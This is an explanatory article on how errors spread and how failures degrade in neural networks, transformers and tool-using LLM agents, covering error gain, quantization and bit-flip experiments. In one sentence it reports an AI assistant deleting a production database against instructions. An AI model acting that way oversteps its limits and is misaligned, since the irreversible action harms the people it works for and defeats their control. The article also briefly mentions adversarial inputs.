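# Error propagation and graceful versus catastrophic failure in neural networks and AI agents

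## Faults, errors and failures, and what it means to fail gracefully

Error propagation occurs when a wrong value in one part of a system produces wrong values in the parts that depend on it. Artificial neural networks pass numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, so a wrong number in an early layer enters the calculations of later layers. A language model, a neural network that continues text, produces its output one piece at a time and uses its earlier output as input for the next piece. In an AI agent, such a model chooses actions to carry out a task, and software executes them. A long task may take hundreds of actions, each starting from the state left by the earlier ones. In any of these systems, an error may disappear, remain unnoticed, or ruin the result. Research on these outcomes draws on fault-tolerant computing, which is older than modern AI, and on recent experiments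 with language models and agents.

### From fault to failure

The terms *fault*, *error* and *failure* are used here as in dependability engineering, the study of computing systems that people can justifiably trust. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions. A *failure* happens at a system's boundary, when the service that users receive departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge the cause to be. Suppose a desk calculator has a cracked contact under the 7 key. The crack is the fault, and it lies dormant until somebody presses 7. The digit missing from the calculator's memory is the error, and the wrong total on the display is the failure. If the user clears the entry first, the error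 disappears and no failure follows.

Many errors disappear before they reach the output, which is called *masking*. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error gets through depends partly on the system's structure, since spare parts may compensate for a damaged one whether or not a designer put them there for that purpose. It also depends on the system's behaviour, since the system may never use the incorrect state, or may overwrite it first. A single artificial neuron shows how the same fault can be masked on one input but not on another. A common kind of neuron adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Suppose a fault adds 2 to the sum. If the correct sum was −3, the neuron computes −1 and still correctly outputs zero. If the correct sum was 0.5, the neuron outputs 2.5, so the error reaches the output.

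Avižienis and colleagues use "masking" more narrowly, for compensation that runs all the time, such as a vote among several copies of a component. They warn that masking can conceal a gradual loss of the redundancy it relies on. If one of three voting copies fails unnoticed, the other two still give correct output until the next fault.

Errors spread between systems because the failure of one component is a fault for whatever depends on it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting language models to outside software. When a tool server returns a wrong result, the server has failed, and the agent that called it faces an external fault. Servers can fail in timing, when the result comes late or never, or in content, when the result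 is wrong. To see how often each occurs, the researchers had a language model sort failure reports from 1,774 public repositories of tool servers. About 71% concerned explicit error messages and 10% concerned timing. The other 19% concerned wrong content with no error message, and these matter most for propagation because nothing alerts the agent. These shares cover only reported failures, and the researchers acknowledge that persistent and reproducible problems are more likely to be reported.

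In an agent's run, a fault can occur long before the failure it causes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. A language model did the tracing, so the figures are rough. In 37 of 88 runs with human labels for comparison, the model placed the origin earlier than the step people had marked as decisive, which is at least compatible with errors staying hidden for a while.

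### Damage inside the system and noise outside it

A neural network that can handle blurred photographs may not be able to handle a broken connection. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015) say in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* that the literature often confuses these two abilities. They use *fault tolerance* only for continued correct operation despite internal damage (lost connections, wrong weights, or neurons with inaccurate outputs). Correct operation on noisy or partial inputs is *robustness*.

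The distinction between robustness and fault tolerance depends on where one draws the system's boundary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classifies resistance to tool timeouts and malformed replies as robustness. That is consistent if the system is only the model and its control software, because a bad reply is then a bad input. For a customer who deals with the whole product, the tool is part of the system and its failure is an internal fault. A claim that an agent is "fault-tolerant" therefore means little unless one knows which boundary its makers had in mind.

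### Two meanings of graceful

Kulakov and colleagues describe *graceful degradation* as a property of the curve that plots a network's performance against the damage done to it. Researchers produce this curve by damaging the network in growing amounts, for instance by setting more and more of its weights to zero, and measuring its performance each time. The network degrades gracefully if performance declines gradually and the remaining function stays usable. It fails catastrophically if performance holds up to some threshold and then collapses. Tests that do little damage can miss the collapse entirely, because the curve looks flat below the threshold. Engineers also can't find the threshold by testing faults one at a time and adding up the effects, because the effects of several faults interact.

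The other meaning concerns harm. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when its harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude larger than that benefit or too large to compare with it. Irreversible harm is especially serious in this sense, as in a case Rabanser and colleagues cite, where Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database against instructions. To an acceptable extent, a *fail-safe* system has only minor failures, and a *fail-stop* system fails only by halting.

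Two hypothetical systems show how far the meanings of graceful failure can differ. The first is a neural network that sorts emergency patients by urgency. As engineers delete its neurons at random, its accuracy falls gradually from 95% to 93% to 90%. But nearly all the new mistakes send people with heart attacks home, and the system gives no warning, so the failures are catastrophic even though accuracy declines gracefully. The second system controls the signals at a railway junction. Two processors compute every setting, and a circuit turns all signals red the first time they disagree. A single fault therefore stops all service at once, but the only consequence is that some trains run late.

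Red signals work because a stopped train is safe. An aircraft can't safely stop mid-flight, and neither can an agent that has charged a customer's card but not yet booked the ticket. Even when stopping is safe, Wang and colleagues note that it can prevent the task from being completed, and they want safety and task completion measured separately.

Rabanser and colleagues do keep them apart. For the curve, they divide an agent's accuracy under injected faults by its accuracy without them, so an agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. For the harm, they compute

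safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

with severity at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. A little arithmetic shows what such a product can hide. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits high-severity violations in 1% of tasks. Most operators would much rather have the first. Rabanser and colleagues report frequency and severity separately as well, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability score, on the ground that an average would bury the rare disaster.

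### Layers, tokens and tool calls

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of input numbers by other numbers, called *weights*, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sums. Training sets the weights, but the network computes the numbers that flow through it, called *activations*, afresh for every input. A corrupted weight therefore stays wrong until somebody reloads it, while an error in an activation lasts for only one computation.

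Current language models are transformers, stacks of near-identical blocks. A transformer represents each *token*, a word or fragment of a word, as a long vector of activations. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual block as two equations, here in simplified notation, with x for the vectors that enter and x′ for those that leave:

h = x + Attention(norm(x))

x′ = h + MLP(norm(h))

*Attention* moves information between tokens. Each token gets a query, a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the query as the information the token needs, the key as what it offers, and the value as the content it contributes. Attention compares a token's query with the keys and uses the results to mix the values. The *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) is a small ordinary network that works on each token separately. *Normalization* rescales a vector to a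 standard size. The common version, which *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) sets out, divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of entries.

The plus signs are the *residual connections*, which add each component's input to its output. The running total, called the residual stream, passes through the whole stack, and attention and the MLP read from it and write to it. Most modern models normalize before each component, whereas the original transformer normalized afterwards, as *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) points out. In these equations, an error in x reaches x′ by two routes. The addition carries it through unchanged, while attention and the MLP may enlarge it, shrink it, or reverse its sign, in which case it partly cancels the unchanged copy.

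After the last block, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks the highest-scoring token, or draws one at random with higher-scoring tokens more likely, then appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stores the keys and values of all past tokens in a *key-value cache* to avoid recomputing them at each step. The model first processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and fills the cache. Each later step then processes one new token and adds its keys and values to the cache.

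An agent runs this process in a loop. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish the agent proper from the *harness*. The agent proper is the model and whatever turns its output into a choice of action, while the harness is the software that runs the loop, executes tools, keeps memory and handles retries. In each round, the model receives the task and the results so far, and writes a tool call consisting of a tool's name and arguments. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the model's context for the next round. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) stress that this closed loop can fail even when every output looks plausible, for instance because the agent relies on stale memory or skips a check.

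### One error through three chains

A hypothetical agent must convert forty invoices from euros to dollars. It has looked up the exchange rate, 1.08, and is about to save it to a file that all the later conversions will use. As the agent's model writes the number, a bit flips in the processor and changes one activation in a middle layer.

The residual stream carries the disturbance through the remaining blocks to the final scores. If the software always takes the top token and "0" leads by a wide margin, the software still picks "0" despite the changed scores, and the text is correct. Experiments are needed to measure how often real bit flips are this harmless. In this example, the disturbance exceeds the margin, so the software picks "8" and the number becomes 1.88.

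The bit flip lasted an instant, but the resulting token stays in the text, and the model takes it as input for everything it writes afterwards. The flip also affects the cache. In every layer above the disturbed one, the keys and values cached for that position were computed from altered activations, and later tokens attend to them. They would have stayed in the cache even if the model had chosen "0".

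The agent now passes 1.88 to the file-writing tool, which checks that the argument is a number and saves it. The agent then uses the saved rate in forty conversions, so the results are wrong even though the multiplication is correct. Replacing the processor would no longer help, because the wrong rate is stored on disk. A range check in the tool could have stopped the error, as could checking the rate against its source. Once the agent has emailed the invoices, correcting them requires the cooperation of forty customers.

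Wang and colleagues describe a released log from a simulated software company in which the error began with a bad decision rather than with hardware, but persisted outside the agent in much the same way. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Resetting the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account's name.

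### The chance that every step goes right

The simplest estimate for a long task supposes that it takes n steps, that the system performs each one correctly with probability p, the *step accuracy*, and that one wrong step spoils the whole. The chance of complete success is then p multiplied by itself n times:

P(success) = pⁿ

If each of n steps independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all succeed is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance is 90% for ten steps, 37% for a hundred, and almost zero for a thousand. When mistakes are rare, pⁿ is close to e^(−n(1 − p)), so the chance of success depends on n(1 − p), the expected number of mistakes. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore allows a task about ten times as long at the same chance of success. The horizon length is the value of n at which pⁿ equals one half, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy.

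Probability theory alone guarantees only that the chance of an error-free run is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each factor is the chance that a step goes right given that all earlier steps did. Replacing every factor with the same p requires assuming *constant accuracy*, but real tasks mix easy and hard steps, and the context the model has to read grows as the task goes on.

One must also assume *independence*, meaning that success at one step does not change the odds of success at the next. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks, which are easy, and has a step accuracy of 98% on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99%, but over a hundred steps it completes 57% of the tasks rather than the 37% expected under independence, because an agent that starts without errors is more likely to be on an easy task. This kind of dependence helps a chain, in which every step has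 to succeed, but hurts a safeguard, in which one success among several is enough. Two reviewers who each miss one mistake in ten will both miss one in a hundred if their lapses are unrelated, but one in ten if they overlook the same mistakes. Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which agents that run on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gives the wrong answer.

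The assumption of *no recovery* is the most pessimistic of the three. It also has an odd side effect: a tendency for one mistake to lead to others makes no difference to the chance of a clean run, since the first mistake has already ended it. Such a tendency matters only where repair is possible. If the system notices and fixes a fraction r of its mistakes before the next step, and accuracy is otherwise constant and independent, the chance of success becomes

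P(success) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

If p is 99% and nine in ten mistakes are repaired, the hundred-step task succeeds 90% of the time. The formula applies only to complete repairs, and correcting the exchange-rate file after the invoices have gone out would not be a complete repair.

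## How a small error grows or fades from layer to layer

In the invoice example, a bit flip disturbed one activation in a middle layer, and its effect on the final scores depended on how each later layer responded. For small disturbances, calculus gives a good approximation of that response.

### The Jacobian and the error gain

Let x be the activations that enter a layer, f(x) the activations that leave it, and δ a small error in x. The error in the layer's output is f(x + δ) − f(x), which is close to Jδ. Here J is the layer's *Jacobian*, a matrix of local sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j gives the change in output i per unit change in input j. The next layer receives Jδ as its own incoming error and multiplies it by its own Jacobian. After L layers, an initial error δ₀ has become

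δ_L ≈ J_L × … × J₂ × J₁ × δ₀

This rule is first-order, so it leaves out terms in δ² and higher powers. It fails when the error is large enough to change the Jacobians, as can happen with a bit flip.

For neurons that output their sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, the Jacobian is the weight matrix with the rows of inactive neurons set to zero. An inactive neuron therefore blocks any error too small to activate it.

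A layer's *error gain* is the length of the outgoing error divided by the length of the incoming one, and it depends on the error's direction. Suppose a layer with two inputs doubles the first and halves the second. An error in the first input has a gain of 2, and an error in the second has a gain of 0.5. If the next layer halves the first value and doubles the second, every error returns to its original size after both layers, even though each layer's maximum gain is 2.

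### Worst-case bounds

The *Lipschitz constant* of a network is the smallest number K such that the distance between any two outputs is at most K times the distance between their inputs. It equals the greatest gain of the whole network's Jacobian over all inputs (*Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, 2024). Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The simplest substitute, used in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023), is the product of the separate layers' greatest gains. For a linear layer, the greatest gain is the largest singular value of its weight matrix.

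The product is an upper bound, but usually a very loose one. For the two layers above it gives 4, while the true gain is 1, because the two layers stretch different directions the most. The bound also has to cover every input, including those that activate neurons ordinary data leaves inactive. A *local* Lipschitz constant covers only the neighbourhood of one input and can be much smaller.

Even a local Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity in the worst direction, and ordinary differences between inputs seldom lie along it. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports that for AlexNet, an image classifier, the ratio of output change to input change between pairs of sample images was 0.0073. The largest local constant was 1.44, about 200 times higher.

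Rounding errors in transformers show a similar gap between worst-case bounds and measured error. According to *LAMP* (2026), the worst-case bounds grow exponentially with depth. In the models *TTrace* (2025) measured, including a Llama language model, the relative error stayed within a small constant multiple of the number format's precision. A large Lipschitz bound is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile, though a small one is useful as a guarantee.

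The worst case matters more when an attacker chooses the error. An *adversarial input* is an ordinary input plus a small change that the attacker picks to lie along high-gain directions. Suppose a layer with 4,096 inputs multiplies errors by 10 in one direction and by 1 in all the others. A random error spreads over all the directions, so its gain is typically about 1.01, while an attacker who finds the sensitive direction gets a gain of 10. Attackers can also target the arithmetic. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) describes a search for inputs that maximize the rounding error inside multimodal language models.

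### One initial error and new errors at every layer

A gain slightly above or below 1 has a large effect over many layers. In a 32-layer network, a constant gain of 1.1 multiplies an initial error by 1.1³², or about 21, while a gain of 0.9 shrinks it to 0.9³², or about 3%, of its original size.

Rounding is different because it adds a new error at every layer. How such errors add up depends on their directions. For two errors a and b,

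|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2a·b

where a·b is the inner product, which is positive if the errors point in similar directions and negative if they oppose each other. For independent errors with no preferred direction, the last term is zero on average, so the squared lengths add. At gain 1, the total then grows with the square root of depth. If all the errors point the same way, the lengths themselves add, and the total grows linearly.

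| Gain per layer | One error of size 1 at the start | Independent errors of size 1 at every layer | Aligned errors of size 1 at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 2.3 | 9.7 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 1.1 | 21 | 46 | 201 |

*Total error after 32 layers, if each layer applies its gain and then adds its own error.*

At gain 0.9, the total error levels off above zero because new errors replace the old ones as they fade. A network of 64 layers would therefore have almost the same total error as one of 32.

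### Order and chaos in random networks

In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) showed what sets the gain in networks with random weights. They drew each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/N, where N is the number of inputs to the layer, and let N become very large. Individual weights then matter little, and averages describe the network well. Physicists use this approach, called *mean-field*, for systems with many interacting particles.

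The error in one neuron's input is a sum of N terms, each a random weight times an incoming error. Since the weights are independent and average zero, the cross terms cancel on average. The squared length of a small error therefore grows at each layer by the factor

χ₁ = σ² × average of (slope)²

where the slope is the rate at which a neuron's output changes with its input. Because χ₁ concerns squared length, the typical error gain is its square root. If χ₁ is below 1, two nearly identical inputs become more alike from layer to layer, and the network is *ordered*. If χ₁ is above 1, they separate, and the network is *chaotic*. The boundary at χ₁ = 1 is the *edge of chaos*.

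For neurons that output either their sum or zero, the slope is 1 or 0. In a random network without biases, each occurs half the time, so χ₁ = σ²/2. A weight variance of 2/N puts such a network exactly at the edge, and 2.42/N gives it a gain of 1.1. With S-shaped neurons, larger weights multiply errors by more, but they also push neurons towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is small. Poole and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger, so a large enough variance makes the network chaotic. The outputs of S-shaped neurons are bounded, so two inputs can't separate without limit and eventually settle at a fixed degree of similarity, typically after about 20 layers.

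An ordered network suppresses the differences between genuine inputs in the same way it suppresses errors. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) calculated that in the ordered phase these differences decay exponentially, over a depth scale of −1/log χ₁ layers. This scale is about 5 layers at χ₁ = 0.81, about 100 at χ₁ = 0.99, and infinite at the edge. They then trained networks of many depths on two standard image collections, and training succeeded only where the depth was not much greater than this scale.

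χ₁ also governs the *gradients*, the signals that training sends backwards through the network to adjust its weights, which vanish in ordered networks and explode in chaotic ones. Random noise at every layer removes the edge between order and chaos. Schoenholz and colleagues showed this for dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random. Two copies of one input, passed through different random selections of neurons, do not stay identical, no matter how one sets the weights.

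The theory assumes wide, fully connected networks with independent random weights, so it describes networks before training. Training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data, so a trained network may respond to errors quite differently from a random one with weights of the same size.

### Residual connections and normalization

A block with a residual connection outputs x + F(x), where F is the block's own computation. If J is the Jacobian of F, the outgoing error is

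δ′ ≈ δ + Jδ

The inner product from the earlier formula determines whether the error grows. Suppose Jδ is 30% as long as δ in every block. If it points at right angles to δ, as a random response nearly does in a space of thousands of dimensions, the gain is √1.09, or about 1.04, and the error grows about fourfold over 32 blocks. If it points the same way as δ, the gain is 1.3 and the error grows more than 4,000-fold. If it points the opposite way, the gain is 0.7 and the error almost disappears.

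Because of normalization, an error's effect depends on its size relative to the signal. Normalization removes any error that only changes a vector's length, but it preserves changes of direction. An error of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 10 turns that vector by almost 6 degrees. The same error turns a vector of length 100 by 0.6 degrees. Attention and the MLP receive the normalized vector, so the error disturbs them about a tenth as much in the second case.

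An error can therefore grow while shrinking relative to the residual stream. If each block enlarges the error by 4% and the residual stream by 6%, after 32 blocks the error is 3.5 times its original size, but its relative size has fallen by almost half. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) follows errors through the same sequence of operations and bounds the error after normalization by the incoming error times a local sensitivity, plus the new rounding error.

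Attention raises a further problem because it mixes tokens. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, extended the theory of random networks to complete transformer blocks. If the initial query and key weights are small, each token attends almost equally to all the others, so every token receives nearly the same average. Over many layers, this makes all tokens alike, which is called *rank collapse*. As in the ordered phase, errors and information disappear together. If the query and key weights are too large, each token attends to a few arbitrary others, which makes training unstable.

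Residual connections counteract rank collapse by preserving each token's own vector. Giorlandino and Goldt multiply that vector by an adjustable factor and calculate the smallest factor that prevents collapse, which depends on the network's depth. When they tested the prediction on a 60-layer transformer trained on short stories, the versions that started in either collapsed regime failed to learn. Their formulas are exact only for infinitely wide networks and infinitely long texts, so they add corrections for realistic sizes. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) describes an earlier rule of the same kind, which chooses initial weights that satisfy the critical conditions for both forward signals and gradients.

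### Rounded weights as a test case

*Quantization* stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and computation. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values before scaling, so almost every weight changes a little, and every layer adds a new error to the error it receives. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) emphasizes that the harm to a model depends on its architecture and on how its residual stream behaves. A single error figure for all layers is therefore a poor guide to that harm.

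In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 64 blocks, to a 4-bit format. The model's accuracy on six benchmarks fell by an average of 0.43 percentage points. When the researchers did the same to a randomly initialized copy of the model, whose weights rounded equally well, the final error was 5.5 times larger in absolute terms and 6.7 times larger relative to the signal. The closeness of the rounded weights to the originals therefore can't alone explain why the errors stayed small in the trained model.

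In the random model, the error grew roughly as depth to the power 0.8, between square-root and linear growth. The new errors were almost exactly at right angles to the inherited ones, so alignment can't explain why the error grew faster than the square root of depth. The new errors probably became larger with depth because each block was also responding to a more distorted input.

In the trained model, new errors tended to point against the inherited ones. Over the first 48 blocks, this opposition cancelled half of what the new errors would otherwise have added to the error's squared length. To test its effect, Chen and colleagues altered the new errors in blocks 17 to 48. Turning each one to a right angle with the inherited error, while keeping its length, almost tripled the final relative error. Reversing the ones that opposed the inherited error raised it more than eightfold. Nearly all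 of the opposition came from the blocks' response to their distorted inputs, and almost none from the rounding of the blocks' own weights. In terms of the residual recursion, training had produced blocks whose Jδ partly opposes δ. Why training does this is still an open question.

The last step, from the final vector to the token scores, reduces the effect further. Rounding turned the final vector by about 12.5 degrees on average, but changed its angle to any one token's direction in the scoring matrix by only about 0.16 degrees. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a turn in an arbitrary direction moves the vector very little towards any one token. The highest-scoring tokens were also the most stable, though rounding still changed the top token at 8 to 13% of positions.

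These averages exclude about 0.28% of positions, where the error grew too large for the opposition to contain. The researchers examined those positions separately and found that only some produced output failures. A model can therefore look very tolerant of rounding on average and still fail badly at a few points in a text.

### Compensating for inherited errors

Engineers can also correct errors as they quantize. GPTQ, a widely used method, takes the layers in order and chooses rounded weights that reproduce each original layer's output on sample text. For this comparison, both versions of the layer receive their input from the layers already rounded. As Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *GPTAQ*, this fits each layer to the original layer's response to a distorted input, so the inherited error passes on. They found that the input error kept rising from block to block in LLaMA3-8B.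 They instead fit each rounded layer to the original layer's output on the undistorted input. If W and X are the original weights and inputs and Ŵ and X̂ their quantized versions, the quantity to minimize changes from |ŴX̂ − WX̂|² to |ŴX̂ − WX|².

Arai and Ichikawa (2025), in *Quantization Error Propagation*, use the same target with an adjustable compensation strength, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). If a layer with a weight of 1 should receive 1 but receives 1.1, full compensation lowers the weight to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so that the output before rounding is the correct value of 1.

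They also claimed that compensation is guaranteed never to increase the final error. Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, refutes this with a network of two weights, both equal to 1. If the first rounds up to 1.1 and the second rounds down to 0.9, the output is 0.99 because the two errors nearly cancel. With compensation, the second weight's target is 0.91, and the same rounding error of −0.1 lowers it to 0.81. The output is then 0.89 because the inherited error no longer offsets the new one.

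This example assumes that the rounding error is the same with and without compensation, which is rarely true of real rounding. Guo gives examples with an actual four-value weight format in which compensation increases the final error. But for linear networks, he proves that compensation with a fixed strength between 0 and 1 never increases the mean-square error if the rounding errors average zero for any inherited error and their variance doesn't depend on the compensation. In one family of such networks, where each layer's rounding adds a relative squared error of 1%, the total after 64 layers is 89% without compensation and stays near 1% with it.

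Real models appear closer to the favourable case. At half strength, compensation makes a layer's error larger only if a measure of cancellation between inherited and new rounding errors exceeds 0.75. Guo found that this measure never exceeded 0.07 in two small language models. This result is compatible with the strong opposition that Chen and colleagues measured, because they attribute almost none of it to the rounding of a block's own weights, which is the part that concerns Guo.

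Engineers fit the correction to a small sample of text, and on new text it increased the error of up to 12 of the 48 weight matrices in one of the small models. Applying the correction at full strength can also be worse than applying it at half strength. For Llama-2-7B with 3-bit weights, Arai and Ichikawa reported a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 10.9 without compensation, 7.9 at half strength and 8.2 at full strength. They attributed the increase from half to full strength to overfitting. In Guo's tests on two models with 8 billion parameters and 4-bit weights, half strength was always better than no compensation, but no rule for choosing the strength consistently beat a simple layer-by-layer one.

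Another approach keeps the same rounding method but gives more bits to the blocks where errors matter most. *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) computes one error score per block, once, and reuses the scores to assign bits under different memory budgets.

Compensation may not be enough when weights are stored in very few bits. Arai and Ichikawa compared 60 combinations of model, rounding method and bit width, and compensation improved 53 of them. The seven exceptions all used 2-bit weights and had a perplexity above 1,000 with or without compensation, so the models were useless for predicting text in either case.

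## What hardware faults do to large language models

Unlike rounding, a hardware fault may change only one number, but it can change that number by a factor of thousands or more, which is too much for the small-error approximation to hold. Researchers study such faults by deliberately flipping bits in a working model or by running models on chips with known defects.

Bits flip for several reasons. A high-energy particle can cause a *soft error*, a one-time flip that leaves the circuit undamaged. A circuit can also deliver its result too late, which becomes more likely as the chip ages or if the operator lowers its voltage to save energy. Some chips have lasting defects that corrupt only certain calculations. Much of the memory in data centres has *error-correcting codes* (ECC), extra bits that let the memory repair a single flipped bit. These codes protect stored numbers but don't check arithmetic.

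### Why the position of the bit matters

Computers store fractional numbers as a sign, a power of two and a fraction. In the 16-bit format float16, five bits give the exponent e, ten give the fraction f, and the value is

±2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

For 0.5, the exponent e is 14 (01110 in binary) and the fraction f is 0. If the top exponent bit flips, e becomes 30 (11110) and the number becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. If the last fraction bit flips, the number changes by only about 0.0005. The bfloat16 format also has 16 bits, but uses eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Its range is far wider, so a single flip can change a number by much more.

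| Flipped bit | Result in float16 | Result in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 0.002 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.5005 | 0.504 |

*What 0.5 becomes when one bit flips.*

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for exponent bits, which holds as long as the result stays finite. Flipping a bit with place value v from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^v, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by 2^v. The top exponent bit has place value 16 in float16 and 128 in bfloat16. It is 0 in every number with magnitude below 2, which includes nearly all the weights of a typical model. No other single flip can raise the magnitude of such a number to 2 or more, so most of the danger comes from one of the sixteen bits.

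### One flipped bit per trial

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) used their fault-injection program, LLMFI, on three language models with about 4 to 9 billion weights (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B). They tested each model on 13 tasks, nine of them multiple-choice and four requiring a worked mathematical solution or a computer program. In each trial, they flipped one bit, either in an activation that a layer had just computed (a *computation fault*) or in a weight (a *memory fault*). The fault occurred while the model processed the prompt, while it produced the first token of its answer, or at a random later token. The researchers chose the location at random and ran ten trials per question.

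Computation faults at the first token caused the largest drop in accuracy on a multiple-choice task, lowering the three models' average on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 83.71% to 79.47%. Memory faults at the first token caused the largest drop on a generative task, lowering the average on the programming test HumanEval from 42.43% to 37.43%. Huang and colleagues report these drops as 4.25% and 5.01%, which are percentage points. One flip reduced the number of correct answers by about 5% on BoolQ and 12% on HumanEval.

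Faults at later tokens had almost no effect on multiple-choice tasks, because the first token already contains the answer. In longer answers, the models recovered less often from faults in early steps than from faults in late ones. A few steps also mattered much more than others. For one mathematics problem, the researchers injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. The answer nearly always stayed correct, except at two steps where accuracy fell by up to 10%. They suspect that such steps produce numbers that the later calculation depends on, like the exchange rate in the invoice example.

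They also varied the place and kind of fault:

- Flips in the stored key-value cache cost only 0.23 to 0.78 points on ARC, a test of school science. The effect varied sharply between neighbouring layers, though. In Phi, accuracy was 82.5% with faults in layer 8 and 73.3% with faults in layer 9, and Huang and colleagues leave the cause open.
- A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many alternative sub-networks and a router that sends each token through a few of them. In the mixture-of-experts version of Phi, a flipped weight cost 0.4 to 1.5 points on two tests, against 0.9 to 2.3 in the ordinary version. Only 20 to 30% of the experts were active, so many flips hit weights that the model never used. Flipped activations did similar damage in both versions. The router itself is very sensitive, but it holds less than 0.1% of the weights.
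- Phi's average over all 13 tasks was 65.5% without faults, 64.0% with one flipped bit in a weight and 61.9% with two in the same weight. The loss therefore a little more than doubled, roughly what one would expect if each flip had its own chance of hitting a dangerous bit.
- Quantized integers tolerated flips best, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. A flip in an 8-bit integer moves it by at most half of the available range. The 32-bit format float32 has as many exponent bits as bfloat16, but a random flip hits the top one in only 1 of 32 cases instead of 1 of 16. This advantage disappears if faults occur at a fixed rate per bit, since each float32 number then has twice as many chances of a flip.

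### Which parts are fragile

Huang and colleagues found that the last three or four blocks were the most vulnerable, and concluded that blocks tend to correct errors from earlier ones. This correction looks weak in their figures, because most of the accuracy loss occurred even when many blocks remained to correct the error. Phi's accuracy on ARC fell from 85.2% to between 81.3% and 82.2% with faults in any of the first 29 blocks, and to about 80.3% with faults in the last three.

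The differences inside a block are larger. An MLP expands its input (in Phi, from 3,072 numbers to 16,384) and later compresses the result back to the original size with a matrix called the *down-projection*. Flips in the down-projection of the last block lowered BoolQ scores by 7 to 10 points, more than flips in any other component. Flips in the expanding projection did the least harm. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that an expansion spreads an error over more numbers and averages it out, while a reduction concentrates it.

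This explanation does not fit the way LLMFI injects computation faults, which is to flip a bit in a component's output. An error in the expanding projection's output still has to pass through the reduction, whereas an error in the down-projection's output arises after it. If reductions amplified errors, flips in the expanding projection's output should do more harm than flips in the down-projection's output, but they did less. The random-network theory does not predict such amplification either. A random matrix stretches an error and the signal by the same average factor, whatever its dimensions, so the relative error stays the same.

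*ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers a better explanation. It also found the down-projection fragile in OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, along with the last matrix of the attention component, which does not reduce dimensions in the same way. Both write to the residual stream, and the model then normalizes the result. Suppose the stream holds 4,096 numbers of size 1, so its length as a vector is 64, and a flip adds 32,768 to one of them. Normalization divides every number by the new length of about 32,768 and multiplies it by 64. The 4,095 correct numbers shrink to about 0.002 each, and the next component receives little except the error. The residual connection then carries the same large number to every later block.

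Errors elsewhere are often limited before they reach the residual stream. Attention turns the match between queries and keys into proportions between 0 and 1, so a huge error in a key can misdirect attention but cannot itself add a huge number to the stream. In the MLP, the nonlinear step after the expansion sets many values close to zero, which probably masks some of the errors there.

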